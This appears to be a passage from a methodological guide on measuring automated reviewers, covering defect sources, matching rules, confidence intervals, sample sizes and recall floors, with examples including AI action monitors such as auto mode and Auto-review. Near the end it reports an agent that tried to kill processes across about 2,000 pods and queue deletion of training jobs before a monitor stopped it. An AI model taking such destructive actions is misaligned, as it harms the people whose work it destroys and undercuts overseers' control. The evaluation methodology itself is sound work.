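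Every source of known defects favours some kinds over others.

| Source | Defects it favours |
|---|---|
| Seeded defects | Small, self-contained problems that someone thought of planting |
| Past bugs traced to the change that caused them | Bugs that people later found and that a single change introduced |
| Work that fails stronger tests | Wrong behaviour that a test can trigger |
| Incidents and reports from real use | Problems that got past existing defences and that someone noticed |
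| Comments by human reviewers | Problems that humans tend to spot |

Seeded defects are easy to produce, and the tester knows exactly where they are, but some turn out not to be errors. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) used one language model to write errors into scientific papers and another to filter out the unsuitable ones. They then checked 40 of them by hand and judged 33 to be valid, 2 not to be errors and 5 to be ambiguous. If that sample is typical, a reviewer that made no mistakes would have a measured recall between 82.5% and 95%. Nguyen and colleagues also worry that errors written by language models may be the kind that language models notice, which would inflate recall.

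One advantage of using past bugs is that they mattered to someone. Pereira and colleagues built the test set described earlier from bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. They kept a bug only if exactly one earlier pull request had last touched the faulty lines. They also had a language model discard bugs that it judged impossible to spot from the code alone. These filters cut 500 bugs to 174. They remove bugs that arise from several changes together or that need outside knowledge to spot, which are probably harder to catch. Even so, the best systems found only about a third of the remaining bugs.

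One bias works in the opposite direction. Bugs that someone traced later had survived the project's review and testing at the time, so the test set lacks the easy bugs that a colleague caught straight away. This suits a team that wants an automated reviewer to run after its human reviewers, but it makes recall look too low for one that runs before them.

A test set can draw on past incidents and also trace flaws to the changes that introduced them. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) started from security tickets at Airbnb, filed by outsiders paid to report vulnerabilities, hired testers and the company's own engineers. Each vulnerability had to be present just before its fix and gone just after. Forty could be traced to the pull request that introduced them, and 49 were usable without tracing, by giving the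 reviewer the code from before the fix. Flaws in authorisation (who is allowed to do what) were far more common than other kinds because of how the three groups search for problems, so the researchers had to use judgment to choose the mix of flaws.

Stronger tests are useful for work that looks correct. Shen, Zhang and Wang's wrong patches came from this source. So did most of the bugs that Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, collected in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. They were mistakes by code-writing language models, and he confirmed each by running the circuit in a simulator. But tests can be wrong too. In 6 of his original 120 pairs, the "buggy" circuit did the same thing as the correct one and failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six pairs accounted for half of all the bugs that reviewers appeared to miss. (Shen and colleagues also had to relabel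 11 of their 90 patches.)

Human review comments are the easiest source to collect in bulk. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds 2,269 test cases from defects that human reviewers raised over several rounds of discussion. Recall on such a set measures agreement with those humans, so an automated reviewer gets no credit for finding a serious bug that they all overlooked.

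### How much the source changes the result

In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) tested five language models on 100 small changes with seeded bugs and on 50 real bug-fix pull requests from eight open-source projects. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 of .847 on the seeded bugs and .066 on the real pull requests. Kumar and colleagues conclude that synthetic tests may overstate ability by up to twelve times.

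That conclusion is too strong, because the two sets differ in much more than where the bugs came from. The median synthetic change had 5 lines and the median real one had 117. No synthetic change was longer than 40 lines, and only two of the real ones fell in the size groups below 50, so the data can't separate the effect of size from the effect of realism. The labels for the real pull requests are also weak, because a program marked every block of code that the fix removed or changed as the location of a bug, and no human checked the result. A reviewer that found the one actual bug could still be marked as missing several others that were only cleanup. And if the models saw these changes as they were merged, they were reviewing the fix for each bug rather than the code that introduced it, so reporting nothing would often have been correct.

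The scoring also seems inconsistent. When Kumar and colleagues combined Haiku's findings with a second model's, keeping whatever either had flagged, recall fell from .293 to between .195 and .226. Adding findings can't lower recall if the scoring is consistent.

Mahmud's comparison is much cleaner. For each of 42 circuit designs, he had a correct version, a version with a real mistake by a language model, and a version with a bug seeded by one small edit. Twelve models reviewed the versions one at a time. They missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the seeded bug in 9 of 504, so the miss rate was about three times as high for real bugs. They rejected the correct designs about equally often in both conditions (22% and 21%), as expected, since the designs were the same. He suggests that real bugs were missed more often because a language model's mistake sits inside code generated to look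 right, while a seeded bug is a single visible slip.

The reviewer missed 5.6% of the real bugs, about three times the 1.8% it missed of the seeded ones. That is a large difference for someone who relies on the reviewer, but it is easy to overlook when the results are written as recall, which was 94.4% on the real bugs and 98.2% on the seeded ones.

Seeded defects are not always easy to find. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the best reviewer of scientific papers was the open-source system OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, which found 71.6% of the errors injected into 24 papers. Its recall varied widely with the type of error.

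| Type of injected error | Recall |
|---|---|
| Flawed experimental design or analysis | 85.2% |
| False claims | 83.3% |
| Faulty reasoning | 70.0% |
| Small edits to the mathematics, such as a flipped sign | 47.3% |

A flipped sign may stand out in a short description of a circuit, but it is easy to miss in a long paper. The overall recall of 71.6% depends on the mix of error types in the test set. The same reviewer would have scored 85% if all the errors had been experimental, and 47% if they had all been small edits to the mathematics. A tester should report recall for each type, then weight the types by how often they occur in real work or by how much damage they do.

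The same study shows that low recall can result from a design choice. Reviewer3, a commercial system, found 26.5% of the injected errors, while GPT-5.5 found 59.8% with a single plain prompt. But Reviewer3 is designed to give authors a handful of high-priority comments, so it will leave many errors unmentioned.

How the test presents the defect also matters. At Airbnb, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 32.5% of the vulnerabilities when Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri showed it the pull request that introduced them, and 71.4% when they gave it the existing code to search. GPT-5.5 scored 52.5% and 61.2%, so the models' ranking reversed, although with so few cases the difference between them could be chance in both settings. The instructions also differed, because for pull requests the researchers told the models that it was better to miss a theoretical problem than to make noise. Claude Opus 4.7 opened no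 files in 12 of the 40 pull requests. A team that wants a reviewer for incoming changes would learn little from having it search existing code, even for the same kinds of vulnerability.

### Correct findings that look like false alarms

Few test sets list every problem in their items. If a reviewer's finding isn't on the list, a scoring program can't determine whether the finding is wrong or the list is incomplete, as in Litvak's test of paper reviewers.

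*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. In half of them, human reviewers had asked for at least one substantive change. In the other half, the researchers found no requested change and no later bug fix that pointed back to the pull request. They treated this second half as clean and counted any comment an automated reviewer made on it as a false positive. In the first half, they counted a comment as a false positive if it matched no change the human reviewers had requested.

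Under these rules, the tools in the main comparison had very low precision, between about 2% and 17%. The best of them, PR-Review running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of 16.7% and a recall of 23.2%. It matched about 220 labelled problems and made 1,101 comments that matched nothing. Its precision was much higher on the pull requests with labelled problems, between 30% and 44% depending on the number of problems. Those figures imply that about 650 of the unmatched comments were on the clean pull requests, an average of 1.3 each.

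Zeng and colleagues conclude that such tools aren't ready for real use because they raise too many false alarms. They may be right, but the data can't establish this because nobody counted how many of the 1,101 comments were correct. Three of the researchers sorted 100 of the comments by cause. In 48 the tool had ignored the surrounding code, in 17 it had treated any large change as a risk, and 16 were too vague to act on. None of the named categories was for correct comments missing from the labels.

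Some may well have been correct. The pull requests with labelled problems had an average of 1.9 each. *OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tests its own reviewer on AACR-Bench, which has 1,505 expert-verified comments on 200 pull requests, or about 7.5 each. The projects differ and AACR-Bench may define a comment more broadly, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that people who try to list every problem find far more than reviewers mention in ordinary work.

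Researchers treat unmatched findings in different ways. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) counts every one as a false positive, even if it correctly identifies an error that existed before the test errors were planted. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) doesn't report precision, on the grounds that the figure would be misleading. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri made the same choice. When Sonnet searched existing code and missed the vulnerability in the ticket, it reported an average of five other problems. In one case it listed eight missing permission checks in the same service, any of which could be real. Leaving out precision is honest, but a team deciding whether to turn on the reviewer still doesn't know how many false alarms to expect.

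A better answer is to adjudicate a sample. The tester draws unmatched findings at random, has competent people decide whether each is right, and applies the result to the rest:

corrected precision = (matched findings + share of the sample that was right × unmatched findings) ÷ all findings

For PR-Review, suppose adjudicators found that 30% of a random sample of unmatched comments were right. That would add about 330 correct comments to the 220 matches and raise precision from 17% to about 42%. If only 10% were right, precision would be 25%. Reading one or two hundred comments is little work for a correction of that size.

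The labels used to calculate the false-alarm rate also need checking. If an adjudicator confirms a problem in an item labeled clean, the item belongs in the defective group, and flagging it counts as a correct detection.

Adjudicators should rely on evidence wherever they can, such as a failing test or a working attack. More opinions from language models are a weak substitute. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents unanimously agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a particular security hole, even though some of them had been assigned to argue the opposite side. A single practical test showed that the hole didn't exist. Some findings will remain undecidable, and adjudicators should report them separately, as *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) does with its "unverifiable" class. Calculating precision twice, once with these findings counted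 as right and once with them counted as wrong, gives a range.

### Why rechecking only the disagreements flatters the reviewer

Rechecking only the items where the reviewer and the labels disagree saves work, but it leaves out defects that both missed. Suppose 1,000 changes include 100 defective ones, but the labels record only 80 of them. If the reviewer also misses some of the other 20, those defects are never rechecked, and its measured recall will be too high.

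| | Reviewer flags | Reviewer passes |
|---|---|---|
| Defective and labelled so | 70 | 10 |
| Defective but labelled clean | 8 | 12 |
| Clean and labelled so | 72 | 828 |

The reviewer's true recall is 78/100, or .78, but measured against the faulty labels it is 70/80, or .875. Suppose someone rechecks every disagreement, which means the 10 apparent misses and the 80 apparent false alarms. All 10 misses are confirmed, and 8 of the false alarms turn out to be catches. Measured recall rises to 78/88, or .886, which is even further from the true value, but the measured false-alarm rate falls from .087 to .079, close to its true value of .080.

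The 12 defects that the labels omit and the reviewer missed cause the trouble. Nobody rechecks them, because the labels and the reviewer agree. Rechecking only disagreements can turn an apparent reviewer error into a success, but it can never reveal a new error. The explanation for Auto-review's missed deletions therefore deserves some caution. The researchers may be right to agree with the reviewer about the cases it missed, but the post doesn't mention a similar check of the cases it caught, some of which may also have been too minor to count.

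The fix is to recheck a random sample of the agreements too. In the example, the reviewer passed 840 changes that were labelled clean. A random quarter of them, 210 changes, would contain about 3 of the 12 hidden defects. Multiplying by 4 gives an estimate of 12 hidden defects, so recall is again 78/100. An estimate based on three defects is rough, but it can be too high or too low instead of always being wrong in the same direction.

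Alternatively, the tester can choose what to recheck using a criterion unrelated to the reviewer's verdicts. Mahmud found his six faulty pairs by inspecting circuits whose output differed only slightly from the correct output.

### Deciding whether a finding matches a defect

Scoring yes-or-no verdicts on whole items is simple, but it gives a reviewer credit even when it flags a defective item for a reason unrelated to the defect. Mahmud had models compare the explanations for all 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts with the real bug, without telling them which reviewer they were judging. A human then checked the verdicts that the models labelled as based on a nonexistent defect. Overall, 94% of the explanations named the real bug. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy circuits, but its recall falls to 41% if it must also explain the bug correctly.

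A matching rule states when a finding counts as having caught a known problem. The finding should point to the same place as the problem. Kumar and colleagues accept a finding that is in the right file, within five lines of the labelled location and of a compatible type, and they send unclear cases to a language model. A five-line tolerance is sensible in a long change, but it covers the whole of a five-line one. Their median synthetic change was five lines long, so the rule was more lenient on the seeded bugs than on the real ones. Nguyen and colleagues avoid line numbers by requiring the reviewer to quote the faulty passage approximately.

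A reviewer can flag the right place but raise the wrong concern, so the test must also check what the comment says. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) strictly requires two human judges to each decide whether a review raises the same concern as the human comment, in the same direction. A judge who says yes must copy out the words that do so. The review may use different wording or propose a different fix, but neutral description does not count. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri instead ask whether a developer who acted on the findings would have largely removed the vulnerability. Pereira and colleagues use a looser standard and accept a comment that "directly relate[s]" to the known bug.

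Each defect should count at most once, and each comment should get credit for at most one defect. Otherwise, five comments about one bug would look like five catches, and a single vague comment about "error handling" could get credit for three bugs. Repeated comments about a bug already caught are neither new catches nor false alarms, although someone still has to read them. The tester should settle these rules before seeing any results, partly because a reviewer tuned against a loose rule will learn to exploit it.

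Most projects use a language model to apply the rule, since people are slow and expensive. The model has its own misses and false alarms, but it can do well on a narrow question. Zeng and colleagues asked judges only whether a review had identified a given labelled problem. On 100 reviews, agreement between any two judges, human or model, ranged from 70.6 to 86.7 on a scale (Cohen's kappa) where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Two of Google's Gemini models agreed most closely. The main judge used by Pereira and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did less well. It matched the majority of three human experts on 71.7% of 60 reviews, and the experts often disagreed with one another. Three different judges mostly agreed on which reviewers were better but not on how high the scores should be, so results from different judges aren't comparable.

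An overall agreement rate like 71.7% has the same fault as F1, because it merges two errors. The tester needs to know how often the judge accepts a true match (call this s) and how often it accepts a false one (f). If the judge reports a recall of m, the corrected recall is

(m − f) ÷ (s − f)

If the judge credits 90% of real catches (s = .9) and wrongly credits 10% of misses (f = .1), a reported recall of .70 means a true recall of .75. A reported recall of .20 means a true recall of only .125, because more than a third of the apparent catches are the judge's mistakes. To estimate s and f, people have to label a few hundred pairs of findings and defects, including many near misses. The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every reviewer, which may not hold if one reviewer writes more persuasively than the others.

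Some judges can also answer "unknown". At Airbnb, Sonnet's 32.5% recall on pull requests is 13 vulnerabilities out of 40, and the judge answered "unknown" on another 7. If all 7 were catches, recall would be 50%.

### Choosing the unit for false alarms

A false-alarm rate needs a denominator, and the choice of denominator can decide which of two reviewers looks noisier. Suppose reviewers C and D examine the same 200 clean changes, which contain 40,000 lines of code and arrive over five working days. C makes one false comment on each of 40 changes. D makes 90 false comments, all on the 15 largest changes.

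| | Reviewer C | Reviewer D |
|---|---|---|
| Share of clean changes flagged | 20% | 7.5% |
| False comments per clean change | .20 | .45 |
| False comments per thousand lines | 1.0 | 2.25 |
| False comments per working day | 8 | 18 |

C flags a larger share of clean changes, but D looks worse by every other measure. If a flag stops a change from being merged, the share flagged is the relevant measure, and C delays eight good changes a day, while D delays three. If comments are only advice, programmers will spend more time reading D's.

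Uneven output like D's occurs in practice. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, the reviewers made 29 of their 128 claims about a single file of 5,335 lines. When one item accounts for so many claims, the average per item is a poor guide to a typical item, so it helps to report the median too.

The three measures that count comments rank C and D the same way only because both reviewed the same changes. Across different projects, the measures can disagree. If one reviewer makes one false comment per 10 changes on a project with 20-line changes, and another makes one per 5 changes on a project with 200-line changes, the first has the lower rate per change but makes five times as many false comments per thousand lines. Lines are a reasonable unit for comparing projects whose changes differ greatly in size. For a reviewer that checks whole papers, the paper is the natural unit.

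The number of false alarms per working day depends on how much work arrives, so one team's figure doesn't apply to another. It is still the best predictor of whether people will put up with the reviewer. For an agent's actions, it may be better to count interruptions than denials. In OpenAI's snapshot, Auto-review's seven denials led to only three interruptions.

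## How many test cases are needed and what to report

A test set is a sample, so the rates measured on it differ somewhat from the reviewer's true rates. Recall is usually less certain than the false-alarm rate because defective items are rare. Anthropic's test of auto mode is typical, with 10,000 ordinary actions but only 52 dangerous ones. Its false-alarm rate of 0.4% (about 40 actions) is compatible with a true rate of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%, while its miss rate of 17% (about 9 actions) is compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic's post gives no interval for the miss rate.

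### Intervals for a single rate

The range of 9% to 30% is a 95% Wilson interval. The textbook alternative, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, works badly when a rate is close to 0 or 1, as a good reviewer's miss rate should be. If the reviewer misses nothing in the test, the textbook interval has zero width, wrongly implying that the reviewer never misses. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) found that in some simulations, textbook "95%" intervals on fewer than 50 cases contained the true rate only 60% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that they contained it 92.5% of the time even with 100 cases. The Wilson interval did well in both studies.

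For x misses on n defects, the interval is centre ± half-width, where

centre = (x + 1.92) ÷ (n + 3.84)

half-width = 1.96 × √(x(n − x)/n + 0.96) ÷ (n + 3.84)

The constants all come from 1.96, the value for 95% confidence, and its square, 3.84. In effect, the formula adds about four imaginary defects, half of them caught and half missed, which pulls extreme results toward 50%. For auto mode, x is 9 and n is 52.

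1. The centre is 10.92 ÷ 55.84, or .1956.
2. Under the root, 9 × 43 ÷ 52 is 7.44, and adding 0.96 gives 8.40. The square root is 2.899.
3. The half-width is 1.96 × 2.899 ÷ 55.84, or .1018.
4. The miss rate is therefore between .094 and .297, and recall is between .703 and .906.

The same formula works for the false-alarm rate, with n as the number of clean items, and for precision, with n as the number of flags. It doesn't work for F1 because F1 isn't a simple proportion.

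To decide whether a reviewer meets a recall floor, we only need the lower end. The lower confidence bound is the lowest true recall that is still compatible with the test result at a stated confidence. To find it exactly, take a candidate recall c and calculate the chance that a reviewer with that recall would miss at most k of n defects:

chance = Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × (1 − c)^i × c^(n − i)

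C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i defects out of n. If the true recall were .80, the chance of missing 9 or fewer of 52 would be 39%, so .80 is quite possible. At .72 the chance is 5.4%, and at .717 it falls to 5%, so the lower bound at 95% confidence is .717. A spreadsheet gives the same answer with BETA.INV(0.05, 43, 10), where 43 is the number of catches and 10 is the number of misses plus one.

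Bowyer and colleagues generally prefer Wilson to exact intervals, which tend to be wider than necessary. For a floor, though, the exact bound has the advantage of guaranteeing that a reviewer whose true recall is below the floor will pass the test at most 5% of the time, however small the test set.

### How many defects it takes to show a floor

The arithmetic is simplest when the reviewer misses nothing. A reviewer with recall c catches n independent defects in a row with probability c^n. To show at 95% confidence that recall is at least c, the tester needs c^n to be at most .05, which means

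n ≥ ln(.05) ÷ ln(c)

For a floor of .90, this is 2.996 ÷ .1054, or 28.4, so the tester needs 29 defects. The rows that allow misses come from the longer formula above.

| Misses allowed | Floor .80 | Floor .90 | Floor .95 | Floor .99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| One | 22 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| Two | 30 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

A reviewer that misses two cases must catch 59 out of 61, an observed recall of .967, to support the claim that its true recall is at least .90. An observed recall of exactly .90 can never support that claim, however large the test set.

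The rule of three approximates the no-miss row: after n cases without a miss, the miss rate is at most about 3/n. The same arithmetic applies to other errors. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with no harmful answers to 520 test prompts could still have a harmful-answer rate of 0.57%. For a false-alarm ceiling, n is the number of clean items. An evaluator in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) raised no false alarms on 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9%, within the 20% tolerance the plan had set in advance.

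The table gives the minimum number of defects, and a good reviewer will often fail a test of that size. With a floor of .90, a reviewer whose true recall is .95 has only a 23% chance of passing the smallest test, which requires catching all 29 defects. The chance of passing rises to 41% with 61 defects and up to two misses allowed, and to 81% with 179 defects and up to 11 misses. A team that expects its reviewer to be only slightly better than the floor should therefore plan for a few hundred defects or accept that the test will probably be inconclusive.

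A team without a recall floor can instead choose how precise its recall estimate should be. By Anglin's figures, a 95% interval of plus or minus 5 percentage points requires 145 defects if recall is about .90 and 245 if it is about .80. Halving the width to plus or minus 2.5 points requires about four times as many. These figures exclude items without defects.

### What weakens these numbers

All these formulas treat the defects as independent, but several defects from one project often resemble one another. If the reviewer doesn't understand a project's permission system, it will probably miss every permission bug there. Anglin adjusts for this with a design effect:

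design effect = 1 + ρ × (B − 1)

B is the number of defects per project, and ρ measures how alike the results within a project are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. Suppose a reviewer catches all 60 defects in a test set with 10 from each of six projects. If ρ is .1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 60 defects give about as much information as 32 independent ones. The lower bound on recall drops from .95 to .91. Anglin recommends a further reduction when there are few groups. With six projects, this would leave the equivalent of about 18 independent defects and a lower bound of .85.

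The effect can be much larger. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tested language models on strategic games, repeating each setup several times. Intervals that allowed for the repetition were a median of 4.1 times as wide as those that assumed independence, about the same widening as discarding 94% of the trials. No correction helps if every defect comes from a single project. The 55 wrong patches that Shen and colleagues used were all for Django, so the intervals apply to similar Django patches and may not hold for other software.

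A language model can also give different verdicts on the same item. According to Indeed's *bootstrap confidence intervals for llm evaluation* (2026), a post by the job-search company's engineers, this happens even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, and the variation can exceed the variation that comes from sampling the items. For a single rate, one run per defect is enough, because the confidence interval already accounts for variation between runs. Running 20 defects three times each should not be counted as 60 cases, because the repeat runs add no new defects. They only give a better estimate of how the reviewer does on those 20. Taking the best of the three runs is a worse mistake, unless the reviewer will also get three tries in daily use.

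If floors differ by severity, each severity class needs its own cases. Suppose 40 of the 100 defects in reviewer A's test are severe and it catches 38 of them. Its observed recall on severe defects is .95, but the lower bound is .85. It would have to catch all 40 to show that its recall is at least .90. Passing several floors is also much harder than passing one. A reviewer with a true recall of .95 in each of three classes, tested on 61 defects per class, would pass a floor of .90 in all three only 7% of the time.

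If a language model judges which findings match which defects, the ordinary interval doesn't account for that model's mistakes. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends prediction-powered inference. People label a random part of the test set, and the tester uses those labels to estimate the judge's bias and correct the overall result. For example, if the judge counts 150 of 200 defects as caught, the uncorrected recall is .75. If people check 50 of those 200 and count 35 as caught where the judge counted 38, the judge overstates recall by an estimated .06, and the corrected recall is .69. The interval must then include the uncertainty from the 50 human labels. Arawjo's software won't report a corrected result with fewer than 15 human labels.

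A lower bound holds only if the team takes the test once, because a team that keeps trying new versions on the same defects will eventually pass by luck.

### Comparing two versions on the same items

To check whether a cheaper version of a reviewer, or one that flags less, is still good enough, a team should run it and the original on the same items. An item that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other, and a paired comparison cancels much of that shared difficulty. Only the items on which the versions disagree then affect the difference in recall.

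For each model, Shen and colleagues compared medium effort with high effort on the same 55 wrong patches. A positive difference means the model missed more of them at medium effort.

| Model | Missed by both | Missed by medium only | Missed by high only | Caught by both | Difference in miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 24 | 2 | 1 | 28 | 1.8 points | −6.5 to 10.8 |
| Sonnet | 25 | 8 | 2 | 20 | 10.9 points | −0.4 to 23.4 |
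| Haiku | 24 | 11 | 4 | 16 | 12.7 points | −1.2 to 26.9 |

McNemar's test checks whether one version is better than another by treating the cases where they disagree as fair coin flips. Opus at low effort and Opus at high effort disagreed on 14 cases, 13 of which favoured high effort. Fourteen fair coin flips would give 13 or more heads only 15 times in 16,384, so high effort almost certainly catches more.

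A team testing a cheaper version usually wants to show that it is not much worse. The non-inferiority margin is the largest loss of recall the team will accept. The cheaper version passes if the whole interval for the loss lies below this margin. Shen and colleagues chose a margin of 15 points. Opus passes because its interval ends at 10.8 points, while Sonnet and Haiku fail.

A common mistake is to conclude that the versions are equally good because an ordinary significance test finds no significant difference. For Haiku, an 11-to-4 split has a two-sided p-value of .12, which most researchers would call not significant, but the data are compatible with medium effort missing an extra 27 wrong patches in every 100.

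The interval is easy to calculate by hand with the Bonett-Price method, which Arawjo recommends for paired yes-or-no results on fewer than 100 items. If b and c are the two counts of disagreements and n is the number of defects,

difference = (b − c) ÷ (n + 2)

half-width = 1.96 × √(b + c + 2 − (b − c)² ÷ (n + 2)) ÷ (n + 2)

For Haiku, the difference is 7 ÷ 57, or 12.3 percentage points, and the half-width is 13.8 points, so the interval runs from −1.5 to 26.1 points. Shen and colleagues used a different method and got nearly the same result. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for paired results, but in Arawjo's simulations the Bonett-Price interval was more reliable in the worst cases and much faster to compute.

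Pairing narrows the interval enough to change the result. If Opus had reviewed one set of 55 wrong patches at medium effort and a different set at high effort, the same miss rates would give an interval of about 19 points either way, too wide for medium effort to pass. The result also depends on 32 patches whose labels are open to dispute. Without them, 23 patches remain, the interval for Opus reaches 23.6 points, and medium effort no longer passes.

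A margin of 15 points is generous, because a reviewer with a recall of .90 could drop to nearly .75 and still count as "not inferior". Tighter margins require many more defects. If the two versions are equally good and disagree on 10% of defects, the test needs about 35 defects for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 15 points, and about 310 with a margin of 5. If a team compares each new version only with the previous one, recall can fall by a few points each time without any version failing the test, so the team should compare each version with a fixed reference version.

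Some disagreements may only be run-to-run noise. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of the Opus reviews at high effort and no verdict changed, but the confidence interval for the share that would change reaches 16%. At that rate, two runs of the same version would disagree on about 9 of the 55 wrong patches, more than the 3 on which medium and high effort disagreed.

### A reporting form

Percentages without counts are hard to check. Anthropic gives the first stage of auto mode a miss rate of 6.6% on the 52 dangerous actions, but no whole number of misses gives that figure, since 3 would be 5.8% and 4 would be 7.7%. It may be an average over several runs, but Anthropic doesn't explain it in the post. Counts can also mislead readers who don't know what was counted. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared how AI developers report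 results at or near zero. One developer had counted repeated attempts at a single task, while another had counted tasks, each attempted 30 times.

The form below lists what a reader needs to judge a reviewer. The counts are reviewer A's, and the other details are invented for the example. Ranges in brackets are 95% Wilson intervals.

| Item | Reviewer A |
|---|---|
| Counts of all four outcomes | 90 catches, 10 misses, 80 false alarms, 820 correct passes |
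| Recall by severity | Severe: 38/40 = .95 (.83 to .99). Minor: 52/60 = .87 (.76 to .93). All: 90/100 = .90 (.83 to .94), exact lower bound .836 |
| False-alarm rate | 80/900 = .089 (.072 to .109) |
| Alarms per unit of work | 170 flags per 1,000 changes, 80 of them false. At 50 changes a day, 4 false alarms a day |
| Base rate | 100/1,000 = .10 (.083 to .120), from consecutive changes across 40 projects |
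| Operating point | Model and instructions as of 1 September, flagging threshold .40, one run per change |
| Source of labels | Two engineers examined every change without seeing the reviewer's verdict. A failing test confirmed each defect |
| Matching rule | A flag is a catch only if its comment identifies the faulty code and describes the actual defect |

Readers can use this form to calculate precision, F1 or any weighted score. They can also see that the test supports a recall floor of .80 for all defects together, but not .85, even though the observed recall is .90.

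If the defective and clean items come from different sources, as in OpenAI's test of Auto-review, the base rate has to come from real traffic, such as a random sample that includes items the reviewer passed.

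## When to set a hard recall floor and when not to

A team that sets a recall floor of .80 chooses reviewer A over reviewer B, whose recall is only .60. It also accepts A's 60 extra false alarms per 1,000 changes, even if no one considered them. Whether this is sensible depends mostly on what happens to the defects a reviewer misses and who has to deal with the false alarms.

### Four ways to state the goal

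A team can state what it wants from a reviewer in four ways. The last column assumes that 10% of changes are defective.

| Goal | Rule | Choice between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted cost | Minimise price of a miss × misses + false alarms | A if a miss is worth more than 2 false alarms, otherwise B |
| Recall floor | Of the versions with recall of at least .80, take the one with the fewest false alarms | A |
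| False-alarm ceiling | Of the versions with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, take the one with the highest recall | B |
| Both limits | Accept only versions with recall of at least .80 and a false-alarm rate of at most 5% | Neither |

Statisticians call the ceiling form Neyman-Pearson classification. Tong, Feng and Li (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics*, give disease diagnosis and spam detection as typical uses. The method caps the chance of misclassifying a member of "class 0" and then minimises the chance of misclassifying a member of the other class. The user chooses which group is class 0, so the same algorithms can enforce a false-alarm ceiling (if class 0 is the clean items) or a recall floor (if it is the defective items).

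Setting both limits can rule out every available version, as it does here. The team then needs a better reviewer, because changing the threshold won't satisfy both limits. When several versions pass, the team still needs a way to choose among them.

A weighted cost lets a large gain on one type of error make up for a small loss on the other, but a recall floor does not. The floor rule rejects any version with recall below the floor, however few false alarms it raises, and ignores any recall gained above the floor. Suppose the floor is .90, and the current version catches 90 of 100 defects with 80 false alarms. If a new version catches 98 with 81 false alarms, the floor rule prefers the current one, which misses eight more defects to avoid one false alarm. The rule would also reject a version that caught 89 defects with only 5 false alarms.

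### The price that a floor implies

Nobody really believes that misses are free above .90 and infinitely bad below it. In practice a floor is a roundabout way of choosing a price, and the team can work out what that price is:

extra false alarms per extra catch = (rise in false-alarm rate ÷ rise in recall) × (clean items ÷ defective items)

For the move from B to A, this gives the prices worked out earlier, 2 false alarms per extra catch at a base rate of 10% and 22 at 1%. A team that sets a floor of .80 and then moves to a project with fewer bugs pays eleven times as much per catch without having decided to. With a weighted cost of, say, 10 false alarms per miss, the same team would use A on the first project and B on the second. (F1 has a hidden price too, but that one changes with the reviewer's score.)

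Raising the recall floor also adds more false alarms for each extra defect caught. Suppose A and B are two settings of one program, and its suspicion scores form one bell curve for clean changes and another for defective ones. Fitting the curves to the results for A and B gives these estimates of false alarms per extra catch at other settings.

| Rise in recall | Price at a 10% base rate | Price at a 1% base rate |
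|---|---|---|
| .60 to .80 | 1.3 | 14 |
| .80 to .90 | 3.4 | 37 |
| .90 to .95 | 7.9 | 87 |
| .95 to .99 | 26 | 290 |

Real scores won't follow bell curves exactly, and the last few points of recall may add even more false alarms than the table shows, since they often depend on odd defects that the reviewer can't recognize. Still, anyone who proposes raising a floor from .95 to .99 "to be safe" should see a table like this first.

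The same calculation can be done with the two operating points Anthropic published for auto mode. Without its second stage, the reviewer's recall would be 10.4 percentage points higher and its false-alarm rate 8.1 points higher. Anthropic doesn't give a base rate, but if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, each extra catch would come with about 780 false blocks. In that case, by running both stages, the company has in effect judged that to be too many. The estimate rests on only 52 dangerous actions, so it could easily be off by a factor of two.

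### Where a floor makes sense

A weighted cost works well for small, frequent losses because they average out, but it works badly for a loss that a team can suffer only once. Anthropic describes a case in which its agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode stopped it. No later check could have undone the damage, and nobody could have said in advance how many false alarms would be worth accepting to prevent it.

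Misses can also go unnoticed forever. A systematic review collects all the studies on a medical question, and screeners typically go through thousands of abstracts to find a few dozen relevant ones. If a program wrongly discards a study, the published review looks the same as if the study had never existed. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020) point out that low recall raises the risk of bias in the review, and that screeners can't know their recall until they have read everything. A weighted cost relies on somebody eventually noticing how much harm the misses do and correcting the weight, but that feedback hardly exists in this field.

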